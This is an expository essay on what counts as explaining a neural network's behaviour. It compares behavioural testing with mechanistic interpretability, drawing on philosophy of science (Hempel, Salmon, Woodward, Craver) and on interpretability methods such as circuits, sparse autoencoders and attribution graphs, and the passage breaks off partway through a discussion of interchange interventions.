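# What counts as an explanation of a neural network's behaviour, and can testing alone explain it?

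## The question and the ideas it rests on

A neural network is a computer program that does arithmetic with many numbers, set by an automatic training procedure rather than chosen by a programmer. Its behaviour is the outputs it gives for a stated set of inputs. Anyone with a copy of a network can run it on any input and read every number inside it. Researchers and philosophers still disagree about what it would take to explain why a network behaves as it does, and in particular about whether a person could explain it by running the network and recording its outputs, without looking inside.

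A very small network illustrates the question. It receives four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. For 17, 52, 3 and 40 it outputs 52, and it gets every other sequence right too. This is a slight idealisation of real networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 similar networks, which were right on 99.92 per cent of sequences on average. What would explain why the network gets every sequence right?

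The network's weights are numbers that are fixed by training and stay the same for every input. This network has 8,320 of them, arranged in seven tables. When a sequence comes in, the network looks up a row of 32 numbers for each of the four items, adds a row that encodes the item's position, and combines the results using the remaining tables. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations, and they change with the input. The last step produces 64 scores, one for each possible answer, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score.

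Anyone with a calculator could work out the network's output for 17, 52, 3 and 40 by hand. But a printout of its 8,320 weights would not explain why it picks the largest number rather than, say, the last one, even though all of its behaviour follows from those weights. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) find it strange that researchers in the field know each part of a network exactly and can repeat any experiment perfectly, yet still do not understand the system. Millière and Buckner (2024) make the same point about large language models, the networks that produce text, in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. They think that one could in principle write such a model out as a single enormous mathematical function, but that this description alone would not explain what the model does in any specific context.

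Some philosophers disagree. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argued in 2021 that a full list of a network's weights does explain its output, however long the list, because a complex explanation is harder to use but is still an explanation. Whether they are right depends on what an explanation is and what exactly is being explained.

### Four things one might want explained

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum. With the largest-number network there are at least four candidates.

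Someone may want to explain a single output, such as why the network gives 52 for a particular input. They may instead want to explain a regularity, such as why the network outputs the largest of four numbers whatever their order. They may also want to explain a failure. In the networks that Gross and colleagues trained, the step that copies a number to the output is unreliable for numbers below about seven, so the network can get a sequence wrong when all its numbers are that small, and one may ask why the problem affects those numbers. Or they may want to explain success on inputs that were not in the training data. About 16.8 million sequences are possible, and if training covered only a small part of them, one may ask why the network gets the rest right.

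Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that people who ask for an explanation of a network are really asking this last question, about generalisation. They note that a network trained on randomised data may memorise its examples and never generalise. A network can therefore do well on its training examples without having learned anything that applies to new inputs, and an account of those results need not cover how it handles new inputs.

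Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, makes a related distinction between methods that explain a single prediction and methods that explain the whole trained model. He points out that most philosophical theories of explanation deal with individual facts or events. A theory built to answer "why 52?" may therefore be of little help to someone asking about the network as a whole.

People easily mistake a regularity for an explanation of its instances. Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, retells an example from the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger. Someone asks why a particular live oak keeps its leaves in winter, and the natural response is that all live oaks do. Bromberger held that this response rejects the question instead of answering it, because the questioner wrongly supposed that this tree was unusual. "It said 52 because it always gives the largest number" works in much the same way. The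 questioner learns that this output is no exception, which may be all they wanted, but not why the regularity holds.

### Describing, predicting, confirming, explaining, understanding

A description of a network can be accurate and complete without explaining anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guidebook, which may record a species' appearance perfectly but explain nothing about its development or behaviour.

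To predict is to say what will happen before finding out. This is also possible without an explanation, and Salmon thinks it is possible even without a scientific law. He imagines trying several figs from one tree, finding them all tasteless, and warning a friend who is about to eat another. The warning is sensible, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with the tree. Someone who has watched the largest-number network succeed ten thousand times can predict its next answer in the same way.

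Confirmation is evidence that a claim is true. If the network names the largest number in each of a million randomly drawn sequences, that strongly confirms the claim that it nearly always does so, but doesn't explain why. Evidence can also support a proposed explanation that later turns out to be false. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, concluded that such an account was never a correct explanation, however good the evidence for it had once been.

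For Hempel and Oppenheim, an explanation answers the question "why?" and not only "what?". That requirement leaves open what counts as an answer to "why?", and most disputes about explaining neural networks begin with that question.

Unlike the other four, understanding is a state of a person. Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, is mainly concerned with whether networks help scientists understand things such as the weather, but the conditions he collects from earlier accounts are general. To understand why something is so, a person must have an explanation of it that is correct at least in central respects, must accept it with some justification, and must be able to reason with it. For the last condition, Beisbart draws on the philosopher Alison Hills's list of abilities, which includes putting the explanation in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion about a similar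 case with slightly different facts. Someone who understands the largest-number network could say what would happen if 12 replaced 52, and why. Beisbart leaves out the feeling of having understood, because people have often had that feeling about explanations that explained very little.

### Explanation as derivation from laws

Modern discussion of explanation starts from Hempel and Oppenheim's paper. One of their examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury briefly drops and then rises. It drops because the glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury. It rises when the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does.

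Hempel and Oppenheim saw two kinds of statement in this account. Some report particular facts: the tube is glass, it holds mercury, and it went into hot water. Others are general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. Together they logically imply that the mercury will fall and then rise. On this view, an explanation is a deductively valid argument whose conclusion is the explanandum. The derivation must require at least one general law, and the premises must be testable and true. The explanandum can also be a regularity. For example, Galileo's law of falling bodies follows from Newton's laws together with the mass and radius of the earth. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, called this the covering-law model, a name that was common by then.

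In this model, explanation and prediction differ only in timing. The same argument from laws and facts explains an event if someone gives it afterwards and predicts the event if someone gives it beforehand. This matters for neural networks because, if every well-founded prediction were also an explanation, a person who had found by testing a law that predicts a network's outputs would also have explained them.

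Testing may not be enough to find a law, because a generalisation can be true without being a law. Salmon, in *The First Decade (1948-57)*, observes that all the apples in his refrigerator may happen to be yellow. This does not explain why any of them is yellow, and a red apple would not turn yellow if he put it in. A law has to support claims about what would happen if things were different. It may be true that no gold sphere weighs more than 100,000 kilograms, but nothing would prevent someone from making one. Nobody could make a sphere of enriched uranium that heavy, because a few kilograms are enough for an explosive chain reaction.

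"This network names the largest of its four inputs" falls between these cases. Like the statement about the refrigerator, it concerns one particular object, but unlike that statement, it supports claims about what would have happened if things had been different. If the 17 had been a 60, for example, the output would have been 60.

The same difficulty affects the argument of Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, who treat the list of weights as the laws and the input as the particular facts. Páez replies with Hempel's own warning that a law cannot be a summary of finitely many particular facts, which is what a list of weights is. This seems right as an objection to treating the weights as laws. One could instead call them particular facts, like the mass of the earth in the derivation of Galileo's law, but then the derivation contains only arithmetic and no law of nature. Páez also objects that nobody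 can verify the weights in a network's inner layers. That may be true for a customer who reaches a network through a company's website, but anyone who has the file of weights can check them.

### Where the covering-law model goes wrong

Starting in the late 1950s, philosophers produced counterexamples that meet Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions for an explanation but plainly do not explain. Two of them have become standard.

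Suppose it is a law that a storm follows whenever a barometer falls sharply. From this law and today's reading, one can deduce that a storm is coming. But the reading does not explain the storm, because low atmospheric pressure causes both. A prediction can therefore be based on a law, reliable and correct without explaining anything, since it may rely on something that only accompanies the real cause. Similarly, an activation inside a network might rise whenever the output is about to be 52 but contribute nothing to that output.

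We can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the sun's elevation and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and this deduction explains the shadow's length. We can also deduce the pole's height from the length of its shadow, the sun's elevation and the same law, but nobody thinks the shadow explains the pole's height. Since both deductions are valid and only one explains, something besides logic must determine the direction of explanation. Similarly, we can infer from the output 52 that the largest input was 52, but the output isn't the reason that number was in the input.

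Salmon splits Hempel and Oppenheim's claim about prediction into two halves. The first is that every explanation could have served as a prediction. This is nearly trivial for deductive arguments, since the conclusion follows from the premises, but it fails if statistical explanations count. Untreated syphilis explains a patient's paresis, a late form of the disease, even though only about a quarter of untreated patients develop it and a doctor should have predicted that this patient would not. The second half is that every prediction could have served as an explanation, and the barometer is a counterexample to it. If the second half were true, a tester who successfully predicted a network's behaviour could claim to have explained it.

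A valid deduction can also rest on an irrelevant fact. Suppose a man casts a spell over some table salt and drops it into water, where it dissolves. All salt under such a spell dissolves in water, so we can deduce that this salt will dissolve, but the spell made no difference. This is perhaps the best argument against accepting the list of weights as an explanation, because the list includes everything and doesn't separate what matters from what does not. Gross and colleagues switched off the part of their networks' calculation that lets position affect which numbers count, and the accuracy did not fall, which a reader could not have guessed from the full list.

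### What would have been different

If the covering-law model lacks relevance and direction, a natural remedy is to build them in from the start. The philosopher James Woodward did so in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997) and, at greater length, in a 2003 book. On his criterion, an explanation shows what would have been different under an intervention, meaning a change made to one thing from outside. On Millière and Buckner's corresponding account of causes, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of its values, while everything else stays fixed.

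This criterion handles the counterexamples. Shortening the pole shortens the shadow, but using a lamp to lengthen the shadow doesn't change the pole. Pushing the barometer's needle down doesn't cause a storm, and salt dissolves with or without the spell. The criterion is about causes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* notes that those who accept it can also accept other kinds of explanation, for instance in mathematics.

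Neural networks suit this approach unusually well, since a researcher can set any internal number to any value and watch the result. But anyone who can rerun the network could find out what would have been different under any intervention, one run at a time, without understanding the network. Woodward's criterion identifies the kind of information that explains, but leaves open whether answers about what would have been different must come from a compact account that a person could state. It also leaves open whether changing the input is enough or researchers must intervene inside the network.

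Part of this dispute is about the level at which an explanation should operate. In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can analyse any machine that processes information, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply them to neural networks. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The small network finds the largest of four numbers because its makers trained it for that task. The algorithmic level covers the procedure. A person might go through the list and remember the largest number so far. The trained networks instead give each number a share of influence that grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in size, then copy the number with the most influence. The implementation level covers the seven tables of weights and the chip that multiplies them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that people know essentially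 everything about neural networks at the implementation level and lack explanations at the other two. For the largest-number network, the computational level is also known, but a list of correct answers would look the same whichever of the two procedures had produced it.

People who accept all of these distinctions still disagree about what an explanation of a network must contain. Some hold that testing is enough, and that once we know what the network does across the inputs that matter, nothing is left to explain. Others hold that an explanation must show the mechanism, meaning the parts inside the network and how they work together to produce the output. A third view is that explaining behaviour means deriving it from a few principles, so that a good explanation is far shorter than a full description of the behaviour. A fourth is that a network has not been explained until a person understands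 the explanation and can reason with it.

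## The view that testing is enough

People who say that testing is enough can mean different things. They may mean that a good record of correct outputs is enough to justify relying on a network, even if nobody can explain it. They may mean that what a network does in its surroundings deserves study in its own right, just as biologists study animal behaviour. Or they may make the bolder claim that a well-designed test is itself an explanation, because it shows what the output depends on.

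### Trust without an explanation

Defenders of opaque systems often cite medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century without knowing how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilise patients' moods for decades, although its mechanism is still uncertain. Theories about mechanisms have sometimes done harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing the breast and much of the surrounding tissue, on the theory that taking more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. This history is a reason for doctors to choose a more accurate diagnostic program over a less accurate one that comes with a plausible explanation.

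In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend this attitude with computational reliabilism, a theory that Durán and Formanek had earlier developed for computer simulations. Reliabilists hold that a person has good reason for a belief if a reliable process produced it, even if the person cannot say how the process works. Most people trust their eyesight on this basis. Durán and Jongsma imagine a system, dose-AI, that calculates doses of chemotherapy. A doctor cannot follow the calculation, but may still believe that a dose is right because dose-AI gets doses right most of the time.

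A program could also build up a good record by luck. Durán and Jongsma formally state the theory this way: a reliable system's next results are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable process that has so far been lucky. This explains why reliability matters but not how to recognise it, so they list four ways to do so. Developers can compare the system's outputs with known solutions and experimental data. They can check whether a result reflects the core of the model or only a poor simplification in it. They can look at how well earlier attempts to design and run such algorithms worked. They can also ask experts, whose judgement Durán and Jongsma consider especially important in medicine. Only some of this is testing in the sense of running the system and observing its outputs. An expert who doubts a dose, for example, draws on knowledge of cancer and drugs that no record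 of the system's outputs contains.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that looking inside is less helpful than it seems. Suppose an engineer writes a second program to show how a skin-cancer classifier reaches its diagnoses, perhaps by shading the parts of the image that mattered most. The doctor needs a reason to believe that the shading shows what the classifier did. If the second program is opaque too, the same problem arises for that program. This is a good argument against explanations that come from a separate program. It is weaker when a researcher changes an activation in the classifier itself and sees the diagnosis change, because that test doesn't rely on a second program. Durán and Jongsma also don't reject transparency altogether. They would add it to their list of signs, and at one point they call it necessary for establishing reliability, which is hard to reconcile with their claim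 that reliabilism does not require it.

They say that a justified belief doesn't settle what to do. A program might correctly report that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Among doctors who accept this prediction and put safety first, some would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

Computational reliabilism is therefore a theory about when to believe an output. A doctor who trusts dose-AI because of its record has confirmation that the dose is right, but no account of why dose-AI arrived at it. Durán and Jongsma think that giving up on explanation altogether would defeat much of the purpose of using AI in medicine. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity is a problem to the extent that it could prevent people from making sure that a model works on new patients, or prevent doctors and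 machines from making good decisions together. Where testing can secure both, an explanation of the model would add little of practical use. This argument defends doing without an explanation, but it doesn't show that the tests have supplied one.

### Behaviour as a subject of its own

Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019), in *Machine behaviour*, proposed a field in which scientists would study AI systems much as they study animals, by observing and experimenting on them in particular surroundings. One reason they give is that companies often keep their code and training data secret, so outsiders can see only inputs and outputs. They also think that even someone who has the code may not be able to explain a system's behaviour from it, because that behaviour depends on the system's surroundings as well as its design. In a flash crash in a financial market, for example, trading programs respond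 to one another within fractions of a second and drive prices down in a way that no one intended. A researcher who took apart one of these programs would miss how they interact, which is an important part of the cause.

Rahwan and colleagues organise the field around four questions that the zoologist Nikolaas Tinbergen asked about animal behaviour. For example, one can ask what mechanism in a bird produces its song, how the individual bird came to sing it, how the song helps the bird survive and breed, and how it evolved in the species. All four kinds of question can also be asked about machines. A recommendation algorithm that keeps people on a website may become common because websites that use it make more money, and this explanation holds whatever calculation the algorithm performs.

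Explaining how a system came to behave as it does also means looking beyond its internal workings. Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that a model trained on the records of pneumonia patients had rated those with asthma as less likely to die than the rest. The hospitals that supplied the records had sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved lives. A test could show that the word "asthma" in a patient's record lowered the predicted risk, but neither testing the model nor tracing its calculations could have revealed that the hospitals' treatment was the reason.

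Rahwan and colleagues propose studying behaviour in its own right, but they don't claim that testing answers everything. Mechanism is still one of their four questions, and they expect that answering it for today's systems will take more research into how those systems work internally.

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, make a similar case about AI agents, programs that use a language model to take a series of actions, such as searching a shop and buying something. They criticise evaluations that record only whether an agent succeeded. They imagine two customer-service agents that satisfy equally many customers. One asks about the problem and works out a solution, while the other immediately offers a full refund. A company using the second agent may soon attract opportunistic complaints. To tell the agents apart, a tester can send them simulated complaints of varying difficulty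 and count the exchanges in each conversation. The agent that always gives refunds will have equally short conversations however hard the complaint is.

They also give a formal definition. Let M(A) be the score of agent A, and let φ(A) be the property of interest, such as the agent's strategy. If two agents have the same score, M(A) = M(B), but differ in the property, φ(A) ≠ φ(B), then the score does not identify the property. A behavioural test, T, is a further measurement of what the agents do. It must give different results whenever the property differs, so if φ(A) ≠ φ(B), then T(A) ≠ T(B).

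This definition sets a high standard, because T has to separate every pair of agents that differ in the property. No T can separate two agents that would take the same actions in every situation, however different their internal calculations are. The definition therefore suits a strategy such as "refund everyone", which is a pattern of action, better than it suits a claim about how an agent calculates.

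Within that limit, a test can be very informative. Cherep and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Raffin and colleagues compared learned controllers for walking robots with simple oscillators, which repeat a fixed rhythm and ignore the robot's sensors. The oscillators were competitive on the usual benchmarks. When the sensor readings became noisy, the learned controllers did much worse, while the oscillators kept working. The benchmark scores had not shown that the learned controllers depended on the sensor readings.

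Cherep and colleagues see research on networks' internal workings as complementary to their own. They accept that it can support strong causal claims, but think its findings are hard to turn into descriptions of behaviour that hold across settings. They suggest using behavioural tests to find the patterns, and having other researchers then work out how the network implements them. They compare this division to Marr's levels of analysis.

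### When a test is an experiment

The comparison with medicine supports a stronger claim than reliabilists take from it. A randomised trial of lithium compares patients who took the drug with similar patients who did not, so it adds to the drug's track record and also shows that lithium caused the difference in their outcomes. "Because they took lithium" is therefore a correct and useful explanation of why the treated patients did better, even though nobody yet knows how lithium works.

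Someone who thinks testing explains behaviour can say the same about a network. Changing the input is an intervention, so a test that does this can meet Woodward's criterion. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) uses "intervention" to mean systematic changes that people make to a system's inputs to understand or control its behaviour, and connects the idea to the statistics of cause and effect.

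Networks are easier to experiment on than patients. A patient cannot both take lithium and not take it over the same months, so a trial has to compare groups, made alike by assigning patients at random. A tester can run the same network, with the same weights, on both versions of an input, so any change in the output must come from the change in the input. The main complication is that many language models choose their words partly at random, which a tester can deal with by repeating the run or reading the probability that the model gives each word.

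Suppose a language model has to continue the sentence "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a drink to", and gives "Anna" a much higher probability than "Tom". A tester then replaces only the second "Tom" with "Paul", and the model gives "Anna" and "Tom" about the same probability. This answers one question, which is why the model preferred "Anna" to "Tom" in the original sentence. The model favoured "Anna" because the second half of the sentence named Tom rather than Paul.

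The answer is correct but rough. Changing the second "Tom" to "Paul" means that Tom's name no longer occurs twice and that Tom no longer gives the drink, and either change could be the one that matters. Another sentence can separate them: "Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom paid, and Paul gave a drink to". Here Tom's name occurs twice but Paul gives the drink. If the repetition matters, the model should still rate "Anna" above "Tom". If it matters who gives the drink, the model should rate them about equally.

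A tester can continue this way and describe more and more exactly what the output depends on. But suppose it depends on whether a name is repeated. The model might raise the score of names that occur once, or it might raise the score of every name and then lower those that occur twice. Both procedures can produce the same final scores, so comparing sentences will not show which one the model uses. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes the same limit for an experiment that replaces a repeated name with a third one. The edit tests whether the model is sensitive to the repetition, but doesn't show where or how the model uses it, or why training produced a model that treats names this way.

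Some researchers therefore change the input as a first step. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) changes a prompt, keeps the model's written response fixed, and measures how the change affects the probabilities of the words in that response. It uses the results to form hypotheses about what the model represents internally, then checks them with activation patching, which replaces an activation from one run with an activation from another. Someone who thinks testing is enough would stop before the patching.

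Cherep, Maes, Singh and three other researchers ran a larger experiment on inputs in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025). Their software alters web pages before they reach an AI agent, so the agent can visit two versions of an online shop that differ only in, say, one product's price or rating. The researchers also varied the profile of the user the agent was shopping for, and added nudges, which are small changes in presentation that steer a choice without removing any option. Because they controlled what differed between the versions, they could attribute a change in the agent's choice to the factor they had altered. They reported that the best agents of the time were far more sensitive than human shoppers to all of these signals.

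This explains individual choices better than a success rate could. If an agent buys one kettle but would have bought another had their ratings been swapped, the ratings help to explain the purchase. The comparison with people is a weaker explanation. The researchers could change a rating while keeping everything else the same, but agents and people differ in many ways at once, and the experiment does not show which of these differences makes agents more sensitive.

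The choice of tests matters as much as their number. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) make this point about networks that psychologists use as models of human thinking. A network may match people well on average and still fail on the comparison that an experiment was designed to make. Shah and colleagues argue that matching people's behaviour does not by itself reveal the mechanism behind it, and that researchers learn more by comparing conditions and by comparing versions of a network that differ in design or training. Comparing conditions counts as testing as defined here, whereas changing a network's design or training goes further because it produces a different network. A few well-chosen pairs of inputs may explain more than thousands of sentences collected without a question in mind.

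### Does "it always does this" explain anything?

The main objection to this view is that testing only restates what needed explaining. Suppose a tester establishes that a shopping agent chooses whichever of two similar products has the higher rating. Someone who asks why it does this, and is told that it always does, may feel they understand it no better than before.

Whether the complaint is fair depends on what the person wanted to know. If they asked why the agent bought this kettle, "because it had the higher rating, and the agent goes by ratings" is informative, since the agent might have gone by price or by the order of the list. If they asked why the agent goes by ratings, the tester has only restated the fact to be explained.

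The usual defence is that a regularity explains its instances, even if it does not explain itself. The covering-law model supports this. The general statement that the agent chooses the higher-rated product and the fact that this kettle had the higher rating together imply that the agent would choose this kettle. The derivation isn't circular as long as the general statement covers more than the purchases already observed.

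The barometer shows that this defence is too simple. Its fall fits the storm into a regularity without explaining it.

The same thing can happen with a shopping agent. Suppose a shop uses its customers' ratings to set both the number of stars beside each product and the order of the list, with the highest-rated product at the top, and the agent buys whatever is at the top. A tester who only watches will find that the agent always buys the product with the most stars, and this pattern will correctly predict every later purchase while the shop keeps the same arrangement. But the stars have no effect on the agent. They match its choices because the ratings determine both, just as low pressure causes both the barometer's fall and the storm.

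The tester can expose the mistake with a designed test, by giving the most stars to a product at the bottom of the list without changing the order. This is like pushing the barometer's needle down by hand. The agent still buys the product at the top, so the stars did not explain its earlier purchases. The stars would have explained those purchases if the agent had switched to the product with the most stars.

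So the barometer case counts against explaining an output by a regularity that someone has only observed. The defence still holds for regularities that someone has tested by changing the input, because when the tester sets the input, no outside factor can cause both the input and the output. Another feature of the input that changes at the same time can still mislead the tester, as when replacing "Tom" removed both the repetition and Tom's role as the giver.

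Testing can also help explain why the agent goes by ratings at all, because a wider regularity can explain a narrower one. Further tests might show that the agent follows anything on the page that looks like a recommendation, including "bestseller" labels and editors' picks. Its use of ratings would then be a special case, much as Galileo's law of falling bodies is a special case of Newton's laws. The wider regularity would also predict how the agent responds to untested kinds of recommendation.

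At some point, though, the tester reaches the widest regularity that the tests support and can't say why it holds. A defender of testing can rightly reply that every explanation stops somewhere, including that of a researcher who opens the network, but the tester's stops earlier. Two agents might follow recommendations in exactly the same way because of quite different calculations, and the tester's explanation would be the same for both. It would fully answer the question of what the agents' choices depend on, but it would not yet explain how either agent turns a recommendation into a choice.

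## The view that an explanation must show the mechanism

People who hold the mechanistic view think an explanation should show how the shopping agent gets from a recommendation to a choice, which the tester's account leaves out. They think a list of what the agent's choices depend on describes its behaviour well but doesn't explain it.

### Parts, activities and organisation

Much of the recent philosophy of mechanisms starts from *Thinking about Mechanisms*, which Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver published in 2000. They define a mechanism as parts and their activities, organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to a finishing one. One of their examples is how a nerve cell passes a signal to its neighbour. When an electrical pulse reaches the end of the first cell, small sacs release a chemical, which drifts across a narrow gap and binds to receptors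 on the second cell. The sacs, the chemical and the receptors are parts, and releasing, drifting and binding are activities. The organisation also matters, because the same parts would not pass on the signal if the gap were a centimetre wide.

Explaining an event by a mechanism differs from explaining it by a law, as Millière and Buckner point out. A law shows that the event was to be expected, whereas a mechanism shows how it came about. Requiring a mechanism also makes clear why a barometer's falling needle does not explain a storm, since no chain of parts and activities leads from the needle to the storm.

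Researchers have found simple mechanisms of this kind in language models. Most language models are transformers, which break text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a long list of numbers for each one. Each layer adds to the numbers in these lists. Components called attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each list separately.

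Suppose the text so far is "A B C A B", and the model should continue the pattern with C. An attention head in an early layer adds a record of the previous token to each token's list, so C's list records that B came before it. At the final B, a head in a later layer copies from C, because C's record matches B, and the model raises C's score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on networks' internal workings, reports that these two kinds of head are enough to produce the behaviour in a small model with two layers and no MLPs. Researchers call such a subset of parts and connections a circuit. The order of the heads matters, because the later head can only match a record that the earlier head has already added.

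### Models that fit and models that explain

An accurate model of a behaviour may contain no mechanism. Craver argued this in *When Mechanistic Models Explain* (2006), using equations that the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. The equations accurately predict the electrical pulse in a squid's nerve fibre. One of them raises a quantity to the fourth power, as if four particles had to move into place before potassium could cross the cell's membrane. Hodgkin and Huxley warned that the success of the equations was no evidence for such particles. Craver concluded that the equations describe how the membrane changes without explaining what changes it. Biologists could explain the changes only after they discovered the proteins that open and close to let charged atoms through.

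Even a proposal about parts and activities may only show how something could happen. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, call this a how-possibly explanation, and contrast it with a how-actually explanation, which identifies the mechanism at work. Their example is economist Thomas Schelling's model, in which counters of two types move around a grid until, say, at least a third of each counter's neighbours are of its own type. The grid separates into blocks of one type. Segregation can therefore arise without strong prejudice, but actual cities may have become segregated in other ways.

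One how-possibly explanation of the networks trained to pick the largest of four numbers is that they go through the list and store the largest number so far. This procedure gives the right outputs, but the trained networks use a different one.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, think researchers draw too sharp a line between studying behaviour and studying mechanisms. Careful tests of unusual cases and failures can favour one candidate procedure over another before anyone looks inside the network. The largest-number networks, for instance, are unreliable when all four numbers are very small. This alone is a reason to doubt the remember-the-largest procedure, which should work equally well for small numbers.

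### Which parts belong to the mechanism?

Most of what happens inside a network has little to do with any particular output, so anyone giving a mechanistic explanation needs a way to decide which parts to include. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver proposed a test he called mutual manipulability. A part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing the part changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes the part. Neuroscientists do both kinds of experiment. Damaging a rat's hippocampus makes the rat worse at learning a maze, and giving a rat a maze to learn changes activity in its hippocampus.

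An activation fails this test if it rises whenever the output is about to be 52 but has no effect on the output. Another activation might have the same value for every input, even though all the later arithmetic depends on it. Removing it would ruin the output, but its value would not change when the network switched tasks, so it is more like a computer's power supply than a step in a particular calculation.

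Both halves of the test are easy to run on a network, since a researcher can change the input and read the activations, or change an activation and read the output. But the test can miss parts. If two components do the same job, removing only one of them may change nothing. Barez and colleagues report that many behaviours have this redundancy.

### Finding the features

Before testing the parts of a network, researchers have to decide what the parts are. Individual neurons, the units inside an MLP, are an obvious choice, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a model uses a list of numbers to represent more properties than the list has entries, so each property corresponds to a pattern across many entries, and the patterns overlap. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis, because neurons can respond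 to several things for other reasons.

A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that researchers train to separate these patterns. It takes a list of activations, h, from one place in the model and converts it into a much longer list, z, in which almost every number is zero. It then uses z to build a list, ĥ, that matches h as closely as possible. Each number in z is the strength of one feature, and each feature adds its own fixed pattern to ĥ in proportion to that strength.

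In the standard version, training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term is the error in the rebuilt list, and the second is the total strength of the active features multiplied by λ, a number the researchers choose. A larger λ makes the autoencoder use fewer features for each activation but usually increases the error. After training, researchers look at the texts on which a feature is strongest and label it, for example as "Texas".

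These labels can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Barez and colleagues describe a feature that seems to respond to words beginning with S but is inactive on "short", because a more specific feature for "short" has absorbed that case. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already assumed a theory in which features are simple patterns that add together and few are active at once.

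Even a correct label does not show that the model uses the feature. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing wooden letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might work out from the ripples what word the letters spell, but the pond does not use the word. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore adopt three requirements from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, and removing that information must make the model worse at its task. The activations must also be able to misrepresent. For example, putting the "Texas" pattern into a run about another state should make the model respond as if the text were about Texas.

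### Linking features in an attribution graph

A set of features does not show a mechanism, because it leaves out how the features affect one another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain that these effects are hard to trace through an MLP with sparse autoencoders alone, because each feature typically involves a very large number of neurons, and each neuron responds nonlinearly to its input. The resulting circuit is either enormous or mixes up what the model does on a particular input with what it does in general.

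They instead used a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. Its features therefore describe what the MLP does to a list of numbers, not only what the list contains. In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic extended the idea in *Circuit Tracing*. Each feature in their cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later layers. Substituting this transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model that is easier to analyse than the original.

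To trace one output, the researchers first run the original model on a prompt. They record which tokens each attention head copied from and how the model rescaled its activations, and keep both fixed in the replacement model. They also add a correction at each layer for the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version.

With all this held fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is the first feature's strength multiplied by a weight for the connections between them. If a "Dallas" feature has strength 4 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.5, it contributes 2 to the "Texas" feature's input. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows leading from the words of the prompt, through the features, to the possible next words. The corrections appear as error nodes, which mark what the features could not account for. Researchers then remove the weakest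 arrows and group similar features so that a person can read the graph.

The corrections guarantee that the replacement model reproduces the original's activations exactly on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the graph is right. Barez and colleagues report a harder test on an 18-layer model, which used the transcoder's outputs without corrections. The most likely next token matched the original model's on only about half of the prompts. The graph also leaves attention unexplained. It can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why an attention head copied it from there.

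### Replacing activations

For these reasons, researchers treat an attribution graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing activations in the original model. One way is to replace an activation with the value it has on another input. In the example of Anna, Tom and the drink, a researcher runs the model on the version with "Paul" in place of the second "Tom", records the activation of one component, and inserts it while the model processes the original sentence. If the score for "Anna" was 3 points above the score for "Tom" and is now 1 point above, the replacement has removed 2 points of the model's preference for "Anna".

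Removing a component's contribution can show whether the model lowers the scores of repeated names, which comparing sentences could not show. If the component lowers them, removing its contribution should raise the score for a repeated name such as "Tom".

Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a stricter version of this experiment, the interchange intervention, which compares a network with a proposed algorithm. Suppose a network adds three numbers. It might add the first two and then the third, or the last two and then the first. Both procedures give the right answer for every input, so testing cannot show which one the network uses.

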